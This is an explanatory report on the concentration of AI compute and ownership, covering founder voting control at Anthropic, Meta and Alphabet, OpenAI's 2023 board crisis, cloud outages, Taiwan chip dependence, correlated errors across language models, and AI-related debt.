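These arrangements have made the market for models more competitive. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced this building programme, and without rich partners it would have found it harder to challenge OpenAI and Google. But the arrangements also make Anthropic more dependent on those partners. According to the commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a draft of Anthropic's filing put its future compute bill at up to $750 billion. That included $111 billion for Google's cloud business, $110 billion for Amazon's, and more than $160 billion to Broadcom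 for TPUs, which Google designed. Google's cloud and TPUs would thus account for more than a third of the total.

In its filing, as Klein quotes it, Anthropic says it is developing its own data-centre infrastructure partly "to help reduce our dependence" on cloud providers. It will lease the buildings and buy some of the equipment directly. If this works, there will be one more large owner of AI chips, though it will still rely on Google's designs and TSMC's factories.

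### How fast a leader's share can grow

A company gains share whenever its compute grows faster than the world's. Its share after *t* years is:

s(t) = s(0) × (leader's growth factor / world growth factor)^t

Here s(0) is the share at the start, and a growth factor is the number compute is multiplied by each year. The formula follows from dividing the leader's compute by the world's after each has grown for *t* years.

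Epoch AI illustrates this with two firms that together use 20 percent of the world's AI compute, roughly the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025. The firms quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, so their share grows by a third each year. After two and a half years their share is 20 × (4/3)^2.5, or 41 percent, and after five years it is 84 percent. The last column below shows how much of each year's new computing power the two firms would need to obtain, ignoring the retirement of old chips.

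| Years from start | Share of world compute | Share of that year's new compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | n/a |
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |
| 6 | 112% | 126% |

The sixth year is impossible. The fifth is hard to believe because every other buyer in the world, including Google's search business and all of China, would have to share 5 percent of the new chips. Some of those buyers are the cloud companies that own the machines, and they would probably outbid the two firms or refuse to rent to them long before then.

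The result is also very sensitive to the growth factors. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Using 3.3 instead of 3 reduces the two firms' share after five years from 84 percent to 52. But the computing power sold each quarter has recently been growing more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total slowed to that rate while the leaders went on quadrupling, they would pass 80 percent in three years. The illustration is good evidence that the leaders could absorb most of the world's compute quickly, but it does not reliably predict when.

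Once the leaders can no longer gain share, their compute can grow only as fast as the world produces chips. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling their compute every year would then require AI capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, even though chips keep delivering more compute per dollar. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Otherwise the leaders' compute would grow more slowly, since even constant spending adds chips to the stock for years. Developers can also train new models on the machines they already have.

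A slowdown of this kind would not undo the concentration, because a firm that can no longer grow faster than the rest of the world keeps the share it has reached. But the illustration is about users of compute, and the two real firms it is based on rent most of their machines. If two tenants used most of the world's AI chips, the owners would depend on them for revenue and might find it as hard to refuse them as the tenants would find it to leave.

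### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models weaken the step in the loop where better models bring in revenue. A customer who can download a model nearly as good as the best has less reason to pay for the best. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

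This gap has persisted. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, and China's DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which uses a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, slightly more than in October 2025.

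The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests may be the better guide. All these figures compare released models. As Raschka notes, a laboratory may have had an equally good model some time before releasing one, in which case the real lag is longer.

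Open models put pressure on prices even when they lag closed models by several months. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same as Kimi, so customers could get that price from a closed model too.

### Cheaper models and personal devices

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of model performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. A small company today may be able to offer a service that only the richest developers could offer last year. Falling costs therefore keep spreading older abilities to more companies, but they do less to spread the newest ones. The demand Sevilla describes also suggests that users respond to cheaper AI largely by using more of it.

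When a model runs on a user's own laptop or phone, no data-centre owner can raise its price, read the user's requests or cut off the service. Memory limits which models can run this way. A laptop with 32 gigabytes could hold at most 64 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, if each took up four bits. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). That is about 47 times what the laptop could hold. Personal devices can take over simpler work, such as summarising a document, but for now they have far too little memory for the best open-weight model. Developers also still need data centres to train the small models.

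### New chips and rivalry among the giants

New chip makers could weaken Nvidia's dominance, as Google already has. They do less to ease the shortage, because their chips need the same scarce packaging and memory. China is trying to build a separate supply. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

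Rivalry among the largest owners is probably the most effective restraint on any one of them. OpenAI, which once relied on Microsoft, has added Google and Amazon as suppliers, and Anthropic rents even from SpaceX, a competitor. An owner that tried to dictate terms to either developer would risk losing its business, at least once existing contracts ended and if another supplier had spare capacity. But this rivalry doesn't reduce the largest owners' combined share. Each invests more for fear of the others, and most outsiders can't afford to join them.

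### Who gains from a short lag

The best open-weight models still need data-centre hardware, but not a hyperscaler's. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.5 terabytes, about the combined memory of 19 H100s. A working service needs more, but many companies and universities could afford it. Others can rent from any provider that offers the model, including the smaller ones outside the five. A short lag therefore protects customers, because if an owner raises prices or withdraws service, they may lose a few months of progress but will still have capable AI.

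It does much less to equalise what people can do with AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a frontier model as agents at the same time. A company with a quarter of that memory could run 8 million to 43 million. An outsider with an equally good model and 600 chips could run a tiny fraction of that. Where the outcome depends on the amount of work done, as in research or software development, the larger owner has the advantage even if the lag falls to zero. Efficient open models would let the same memory run billions of agents, but the largest owners can run those models too.

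The supply of open weights also depends on companies that may have reasons to stop releasing them. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because investment follows revenue. A developer that gives its model away lets competitors earn money from running it, and China's leading AI firms already earn little. A cloud company has less to lose from giving a model away, since it profits from running models regardless of who made them. That may help explain why the best American open-weight model now comes from Amazon, which owns an eighth of the world's AI compute.

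## How shareholdings become personal control

No one person controls Amazon. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, holds about a tenth of the votes, and the other shareholders could outvote him on anything. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61 percent, so the other shareholders can't outvote him even if they all vote together. Critics who warn that a small group of people, and not just a small group of companies, controls AI infrastructure are therefore right about only some of the owners.

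In an American company, shareholders normally elect the directors, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Anyone who can replace most of the directors can overrule the board and, in practice, decide who runs the company. If every share carries one vote, replacing them takes more than half of the votes cast. Founders have used several methods to get the same control with far less of the stock.

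### Control with a small stake

A company with dual-class shares sells one kind to the public and gives its founders another kind with more votes. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *e* of the equity and has *k* votes per share, while everyone else has one. The founder's fraction of the votes is:

votes = *ke* / (*ke* + 1 − *e*)

If a founder owns a fraction *e* of the equity in shares with *k* votes each, and all other shares have one vote, the founder holds *ke* / (*ke* + 1 − *e*) of the votes. With ten votes per share, a founder who owns 10 percent of the equity has about 53 percent of the votes. A majority requires owning more than 1/(*k* + 1) of the equity, which is just over 9 percent at ten votes per share and just under 5 percent at twenty.

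Zuckerberg owns roughly 13.5 percent of Meta's equity, mostly in ten-vote shares, and the formula gives him 61 percent of the votes. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has also issued shares with no votes. If these make up a fraction *n* of the equity, the stake needed for a majority falls to (1 − *n*)/(*k* + 1). About 45 percent of Alphabet's stock has no votes, so 5 percent in ten-vote shares could be enough. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, need slightly more because a few other people also hold ten-vote shares. Together they have just over half the votes through ten-vote shares that make up about 6 percent of the company's stock.

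Other arrangements cut the link between votes and ownership altogether. A founder share gives a named group a fixed percentage of the votes, however little stock its members keep. A company can also give a nonprofit or a trust the right to choose its directors. Nonprofits and trusts have no shareholders, and their directors or trustees usually pick their own successors.

Of the companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 41 percent had shares with unequal voting rights, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

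### Who can replace the board

The table's percentages for Meta, Alphabet, Oracle, Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft are approximate and based on the companies' 2025 filings. The figure for SpaceX predates its merger with xAI.

| Company | Votes held by founders or other insiders | Who can replace most of the board |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, 79% | Musk |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, 61% | Zuckerberg |
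| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, 52% together | Page and Brin, if they agree |
| Oracle | Larry Ellison, 40% | Ellison, with some outside support |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, 50.1% on most matters | A trust, with some limits |
| OpenAI | None in board elections | A nonprofit foundation |
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos, 10% | Dispersed shareholders |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang, under 4% | Dispersed shareholders |
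| Microsoft | All directors and executives, under 1% | Dispersed shareholders |

Zuckerberg and Musk each run the company they control, so a board that wanted to dismiss either man would need his consent. Page and Brin left the management of Alphabet to Sundar Pichai, but together they could have the board replace him. Each has only about a quarter of the votes, so one founder acting without the other would need support from outside shareholders. Ellison has no special shares at Oracle. Even if every shareholder voted, he would need only one in six of the votes he doesn't own for a majority, and he needs fewer when some shareholders don't vote.

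Google, Meta and SpaceX owned about 39 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Oracle's share brings the total to 44 percent. Five people therefore have, or nearly have, enough votes to decide what happens to that compute. This is the best evidence that the concern applies to individuals. But the five aren't a single bloc, since their companies compete, and SpaceX has rented one of its two large data centres to a developer that none of them controls.

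The claim of personal control is weak for Microsoft and Amazon, which owned another 30 percent. Their chief executives have great day-to-day power, but the directors can dismiss them and shareholders can replace the directors. Bezos can spend his own fortune on politics, but he cannot force a decision on Amazon that its other shareholders oppose. The claim is also weak for Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which are in the most concentrated parts of the supply chain but have no controlling owner. The companies with the fewest competitors are therefore not the ones where a founder has the most power.

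### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for that sale, describes a division of power between two bodies, each holding one special share with no right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company, uses its share to elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company set up by seven co-founders holds the other share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors.

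The board has seven seats. The trust fills four, and the founders' votes decide the other three. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the founders keep their 50.1 percent however many new shares Anthropic sells. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting stock, so their influence has to come from other sources, such as their contracts to supply Anthropic with compute.

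Anthropic's seven founders have far more voting power than their financial stake would suggest. Each owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg, who also reports that 846.8 million shares amount to about 5 percent of the company. Together, the founders therefore own roughly 10 percent. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2 percent. Under an ordinary dual-class arrangement, they would then need about 49 votes per share to hold 50.1 percent of the vote. The founders can give away their stock without losing any of the special share's power, whereas Zuckerberg would lose votes if he sold most of his.

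Four of the seven founders must agree, however, to decide how the special share votes. Without a majority, its votes follow the split among public shareholders. The share lapses once the joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch report, adds that the founders may choose to end their control ten years after the listing. Control could become more personal before the share lapses, because two founders could cast the 50.1 percent if only three remained. Dina's *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026) reports that the founders may also name confidential, ranked successors. If successors count towards the minimum of three, the arrangement could outlast the founders.

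The trust's power has no end date. After the founders' control ends, the trust would keep its power until shareholders with 85 percent of the ordinary stock voted to end it, or until the trust withdrew with the board's approval. The trustees elect their own successors. They include the chair, Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

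On paper, the trust can overrule the founders on who runs the company, because its four directors could together dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. At the time of the filing, however, the trust lacked a majority because one of its four seats had been vacant since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), found that under the rules in force in early October, the chief executive could break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He would presumably have one in a vote on his own job, but a tied vote would still leave him in place.

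Filling the seat would not fully settle the matter. When the trust appoints a particular one of its four directors, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, a committee of the board can withhold approval and put the decision to an employee vote. The trust needs all four seats for a majority, so a dispute over this one could decide who controls the board. Mowshowitz (2026) therefore concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and can overrule the trust if employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

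His conclusion is plausible as a forecast, but it depends on the trustees choosing directors who go along with the founders, or on employees taking the founders' side. Anthropic's founders have less power over their board than Zuckerberg has over his. Outsiders could not easily judge how much less, because by 7 October Anthropic had published neither the trust's governing agreement nor a separate voting agreement that might restrict the trust's choice of directors.

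### Protection from investors

Founders defend these arrangements as protection against impatient shareholders. A company that delays a product to make it safer may lose revenue, and shareholders who care mainly about the next few quarters could vote for directors who would release it sooner. In The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, people familiar with Anthropic's plans said one purpose of the founders' extra votes was insulation from outside shareholders. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the lawyers who designed the trust presented it as a way to help AI develop safely and responsibly.

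Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh profit alongside a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. That makes it harder for investors to sue directors who put safety first. But the public cannot enforce the stated purpose, because Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over it.

Investors have often done well under founder control. Ritter found that technology companies with dual-class shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control caused the difference, since founders of sought-after companies are in a better position to demand extra votes than founders who are desperate for money. Share prices are also a poor measure of harm to people who own no shares.

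Special votes protect a founder's plans, whether cautious or reckless. Zuckerberg spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality, which many of Meta's investors disliked. Meta's share price fell by almost two-thirds in 2022, and he announced more than 20,000 job cuts over the following months. Shareholders could not outvote him, but they influenced him by selling. If the spending had been profitable but dangerous to the public, neither their selling nor their votes would have helped.

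Critics object that nobody outside such a company can correct its founders. At Anthropic, the trustees and employees can act as a check, but the founders helped select the first trustees, and the employees work for the founders. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar interviewed in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The same is true of the choice of founders. A supporter of the arrangement has to believe that these particular people will make safer decisions than investors would, and keep doing so as they become richer and more powerful.

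Protection from investors also doesn't remove other commercial pressures. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. A founder with 50.1 percent of the votes can ignore a shareholder who wants faster growth but still has to respond to a competitor with a better model. Because the trust already chose most of Anthropic's directors, the founders' share of the votes adds fairly little protection against investor influence on the board. It matters more for other shareholder votes and as a counterweight to the trust.

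### OpenAI's board in 2023

OpenAI had already tried giving investors no say in choosing directors. A nonprofit board controlled the business, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, owned no equity in it, so he had no power under the voting formula. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

After the board dismissed Altman, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Microsoft had also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its compute. Four days after the dismissal, Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous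 model. But it does show that a board with an undisputed legal right to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to make the decision last.

This is a problem for the defence, because rules that denied investors a vote did not protect the board from the company that supplied OpenAI's money and computers. Employees also had financial reasons to want stability, since many expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The case also complicates the critics' objection, because Altman's power depended on people who were free to withdraw their support, while Zuckerberg's comes from shares that nobody can take away. Counting votes therefore misses some personal control, such as Altman's, though that control may be easier to lose. Anthropic's rules now give employees a formal role in a dispute over the board, which 凤凰网 likens to the power that OpenAI's staff used informally.

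When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26 percent stake. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can block a model's release even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Because state attorneys general supervise charities, public officials gained a say in OpenAI's governance that they have never had at Meta or SpaceX.

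Most of the new checks still depend on people close to the business. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board they are supposed to supervise. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became a foundation director in September 2026 and attends the business's board without a vote. Aprill considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly to hand out grants.

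Neither company lets its shareholders decide whether to release a new model. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses the dangers and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough, unless the safety committee steps in. Anthropic's trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Frazier said he had not seen any explicit requirement in the company's filing that such decisions go to the board.

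## What fails together when many depend on a few

Owners of AI infrastructure can do widespread harm without meaning to. A bug at a cloud company can halt work at thousands of organisations at once, and a flaw in a popular model can lead all its users into the same mistake. A developer that cannot pay its debts can put its lenders and suppliers in financial trouble too. These are systemic risks in the sense that financial regulators use the term, and they would exist even if every owner were careful and honest.

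### Ten hospitals and one supplier

Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI service with a 1 percent chance of failing on any given day. If each has its own supplier and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten lose the service on the same day is 10⁻²⁰, which in practice means never. If all ten share one supplier, the chance is 1 percent, which works out to three or four days a year. The average number of hospitals without service is 0.1 a day in both cases.

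A large supplier may well be more reliable than a small one, because it can afford better engineers and more spare equipment. The last column below is for a shared supplier that is ten times more reliable.

| | Ten independent suppliers, each failing on 1% of days | One shared supplier, failing on 1% of days | One shared supplier, failing on 0.1% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals down | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
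| Chance that at least one is down | 9.6% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that three or more are down | 0.011% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all ten are down | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% | 0.1% |

The better supplier reduces the average harm to patients by nine-tenths, but all ten hospitals still lose service at the same time about once every three years. A hospital that loses service can send patients to its neighbours, but this doesn't help if the neighbours have lost service too.

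Whether sharing a supplier is worth the risk depends on how many hospitals the region can cope with losing at once. If it can cope with two down but not three, independent suppliers cause a crisis about once in 24 years, and the reliable shared supplier causes one about nine times as often. If even two are too many, the shared supplier is safer, because it fails on about 0.1 percent of days, while two or more independent suppliers fail together on 0.43 percent.

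The figure of 10⁻²⁰ also assumes that the suppliers are completely independent, which real suppliers never are. If all ten relied on one software component that failed on one day in 100,000, the chance of all ten failing on a given day would be at least 10⁻⁵, and adding more suppliers that relied on the same component would not lower that minimum.

### Cloud outages

Several large outages in 2025 began with small errors that automated systems then spread.

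| Date | Company | Cause | Duration | Services affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Google | Blank fields in a policy crashed the system that checks requests | Over 7 hours | Spotify, Discord, some Cloudflare services |
| 20 October 2025 | Amazon | Two automated processes clashed and erased a database's network address | About 15 hours | Snapchat, Signal, several British banks |
| 29 October 2025 | Microsoft | A faulty configuration change | Over 8 hours | Microsoft 365, Xbox, Alaska Airlines |
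| 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare | An oversized file crashed the software that handles traffic | Nearly 6 hours | ChatGPT, Claude, X |

Cloudflare carries and protects other companies' web traffic. It is not a hyperscaler, but its failure cut many people off from two leading AI services. A list of chip owners therefore misses some of the places where one fault can cut off many users at once.

*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that a Microsoft outage in November 2026 affected police departments, schools and governments, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. A hospital that paid for Anthropic's model as a backup for OpenAI's could have had trouble with both. Haranas attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, and much less to cyberattacks. Attacks play a larger part in ordinary downtime, causing about 30 percent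 of all incidents, according to figures from the software company Splunk cited in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026).

Cloud companies divide their networks into regions so that a fault in one need not affect the others. But customers crowd into some regions, and the October 2025 failure began in Amazon's busiest, in Virginia. *A Year of AWS Outages* (Schmidt, 2026) cites monitoring data in which that region did nearly three times worse in 2025 than Amazon's next worst. A customer can run its service in two regions or on two clouds, but it has to keep both copies of its data synchronized and pay for machines that mostly sit idle.

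Idle machines are especially expensive in AI, where chips are scarce. Google's cloud business uses about half of Google's AI chips, or an eighth of the world's total. If all those chips failed and the customers tried to move, the other owners would have to find about 17 percent more capacity at short notice. Many customers would probably have to wait.

The outages in the table all ended within a day, and most of the harm was lost business and inconvenience. They are strong evidence that a single fault can spread widely, but much weaker evidence that it can cause lasting damage. Outages would do more damage if organisations gave up the ability to work without AI. A hospital that uses a model to draft notes can go back to typing them as long as it still employs enough people to do so.

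### Chips from Taiwan

Having several cloud companies does not protect against the failure of a supplier they all share. TSMC makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and makes most of them in Taiwan. The island has frequent earthquakes and imports nearly all its fuel, and China claims it as its territory.

Earthquakes have so far done little lasting harm to TSMC's chip production. After a quake of about magnitude 7.2 in April 2024, the company had more than 70 percent of its equipment working again within ten hours. A war or blockade could stop production for much longer, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate how likely that is.

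If Taiwan stopped supplying chips, data centres would keep running on the ones they already had. Suppose that the world's AI compute would otherwise triple in a year, and that the loss cut the supply of new chips by 90 percent. After a year, the world would have 1.2 times as much compute as it started with, or 40 percent of what everyone had planned for. Prices would rise, and developers that had borrowed on the expectation of rapid growth would struggle to repay their debts. The companies that already owned most of the chips would keep their lead, because no newcomer could buy enough to catch up.

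TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but in 2025 it still sent them to Taiwan for packaging, so the new factory did not end the dependence on Taiwan.

### One mistake, many users

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many people rely on the same algorithm, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the idea in 2021. They showed that a scoring rule can be the best choice for each firm and still leave society worse off when all firms adopt it. If ten lenders use the same model and it wrongly treats a career break as a warning sign, all ten reject an applicant whom one of them might have accepted if they had used different models.

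Users of the same model share its flaws, and switching to another company's model may not help much, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, while random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

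Similar errors make it harder to use one model to check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If each model is wrong 10 percent of the time and the errors are independent, both are wrong 1 percent of the time. A correlation of 0.3 raises that to 3.7 percent. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with a second type of classifier it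 rose slightly.

Taking a majority vote among many models can be less accurate than using the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but wrong answers won the vote too often.

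*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) comes closest to the hospital example. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 models failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. Estimating that share from how often each pair of models failed together gives only 2.3 percent. Comparing suppliers two at a time can therefore seriously understate the chance that all of them fail. Seventeen cases are not many, though, and errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

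Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, challenge the usual interpretation of such results, since two students who both fail the hardest question in an exam have not necessarily copied from each other. When the researchers allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess correlation in earlier data shrank, and some of it became slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that exposed a blind spot common to all models would look hard. They conclude that it is impossible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

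*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also provides direct evidence of diversity among models. Claude's and Gemini's deviations on 62 tasks had a correlation of only 0.12, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. This conflicts with the finding that better models err more alike, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the choice of task.

Why all models fail together, whether because they are alike or because the case is hard, matters little to a hospital but a great deal to the argument about ownership. On Kim and colleagues' two sets of exam questions, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies, after allowing for accuracy and other features. Breaking up the largest developers would therefore do little to make models' errors more diverse. Concentration is a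 greater danger when most customers use the same model, because a faulty update reaches all of them on the same day.

### Hiring, forecasting and trading

Correlated errors can shut some people out completely. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. If all the firms used one model for the same job, 75 percent would get none.

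Some of those applicants were poorly qualified, so not every exclusion was a mistake. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire one person, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the favoured applicants could choose among several offers.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Part of this correlation comes from the measure, since two forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular bias. Spiro also looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters after ChatGPT appeared and found none, but the test was too weak to detect a small effect.

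In financial markets, correlated errors move prices. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measure how much error is left when *N* traders act together:

variance of the average error = *σ*²[(1 − *ρ*)/*N* + *ρ*]

Here *σ*² is the variance of one trader's error and *ρ* is the average correlation between traders. Adding traders shrinks the first term towards zero and leaves the second unchanged. Among the seven models they tested, the second term was about half of a single model's variance, and the correlation was higher among more capable models.

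The same paper simulated a market in which language models traded a single asset. With good information, they brought the price closer to the asset's true value than random traders did. When every model received commentary falsely claiming that the asset's stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. This was a severe test, because the commentary was unanimous and told the models to use the lower value, while real traders usually see conflicting opinions.

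AI traders can also deepen a crash without false information. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) added 400 agents to a simulated market. The agents sold when prices fell, which deepened a crash from 9.2 percent to 17.3 percent. Automatic halts and firm loss limits outside the model removed the effect.

Experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether AI agents follow the crowd more than people do. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that without incentives, language models' choices were much more alike than people's. But *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hansen and Lee gave models a herding test that finance professionals had taken earlier. The models followed their own information 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals.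 Still, agents that ignore the crowd can make the same trade if they read the same news and interpret it the same way.

### Borrowed money

Fortune (2026) notes that for most of the AI boom, large technology companies paid for data centres mainly out of their profits, which reassured investors. Shareholders bear the loss if a data centre paid for this way goes unused. If the company borrowed to build it, its lenders may lose money too, and those with large debts of their own can fail in turn.

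The hyperscalers' borrowing has grown quickly. The Bank of England expects their AI-related bond issues to more than double in 2026 and exceed $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Globe and Mail puts their debt financing much higher, at about $570 billion, perhaps because it counts other kinds of borrowing.

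These companies still have large profits to fall back on. West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion in 2026, so bonds on the scale the Bank describes would cover less than half. Smaller cloud companies and developers have much less profit to draw on.

Deals in which suppliers finance their own customers could spread losses further. The investment adviser Alhambra Partners points out that Nvidia invests some of its cash in the developers that lease its chips from cloud companies. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, the developer spends it all on renting compute, and the cloud company spends that rent on chips. The chip maker and the cloud company would each report $10 billion in sales, although no customer outside these three companies had paid anything.

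This can be a sensible investment if the developer later finds enough paying customers. If it doesn't, the chip maker loses its investment and a source of orders at the same time, and the cloud company has chips that nobody is renting. Broadcom's promise to cover losses on $30 billion of debt for Anthropic's machines carries a similar danger, which bankers call wrong-way risk. Anthropic would be most likely to stop paying in a slump, just when Broadcom's own chip sales were falling.

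The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another. It also says that banks and other financial firms are becoming more connected through common technologies and providers, so a technical failure could set off a financial one. But it found that recent stress had spread little between markets and that the British financial system had coped well, so its warning of a growing risk is not evidence that a crisis has begun.

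### The share falls of autumn 2026

AI companies also make up a large part of ordinary people's savings. The Globe and Mail calculates that a handful of leading companies account for about 36 percent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, compared with about 26 percent for their counterparts in 1999. If these companies lost half their value and no other share moved, the index would fall about 18 percent. A pension fund that tracks the index can therefore depend heavily on one industry even though it holds 500 companies.

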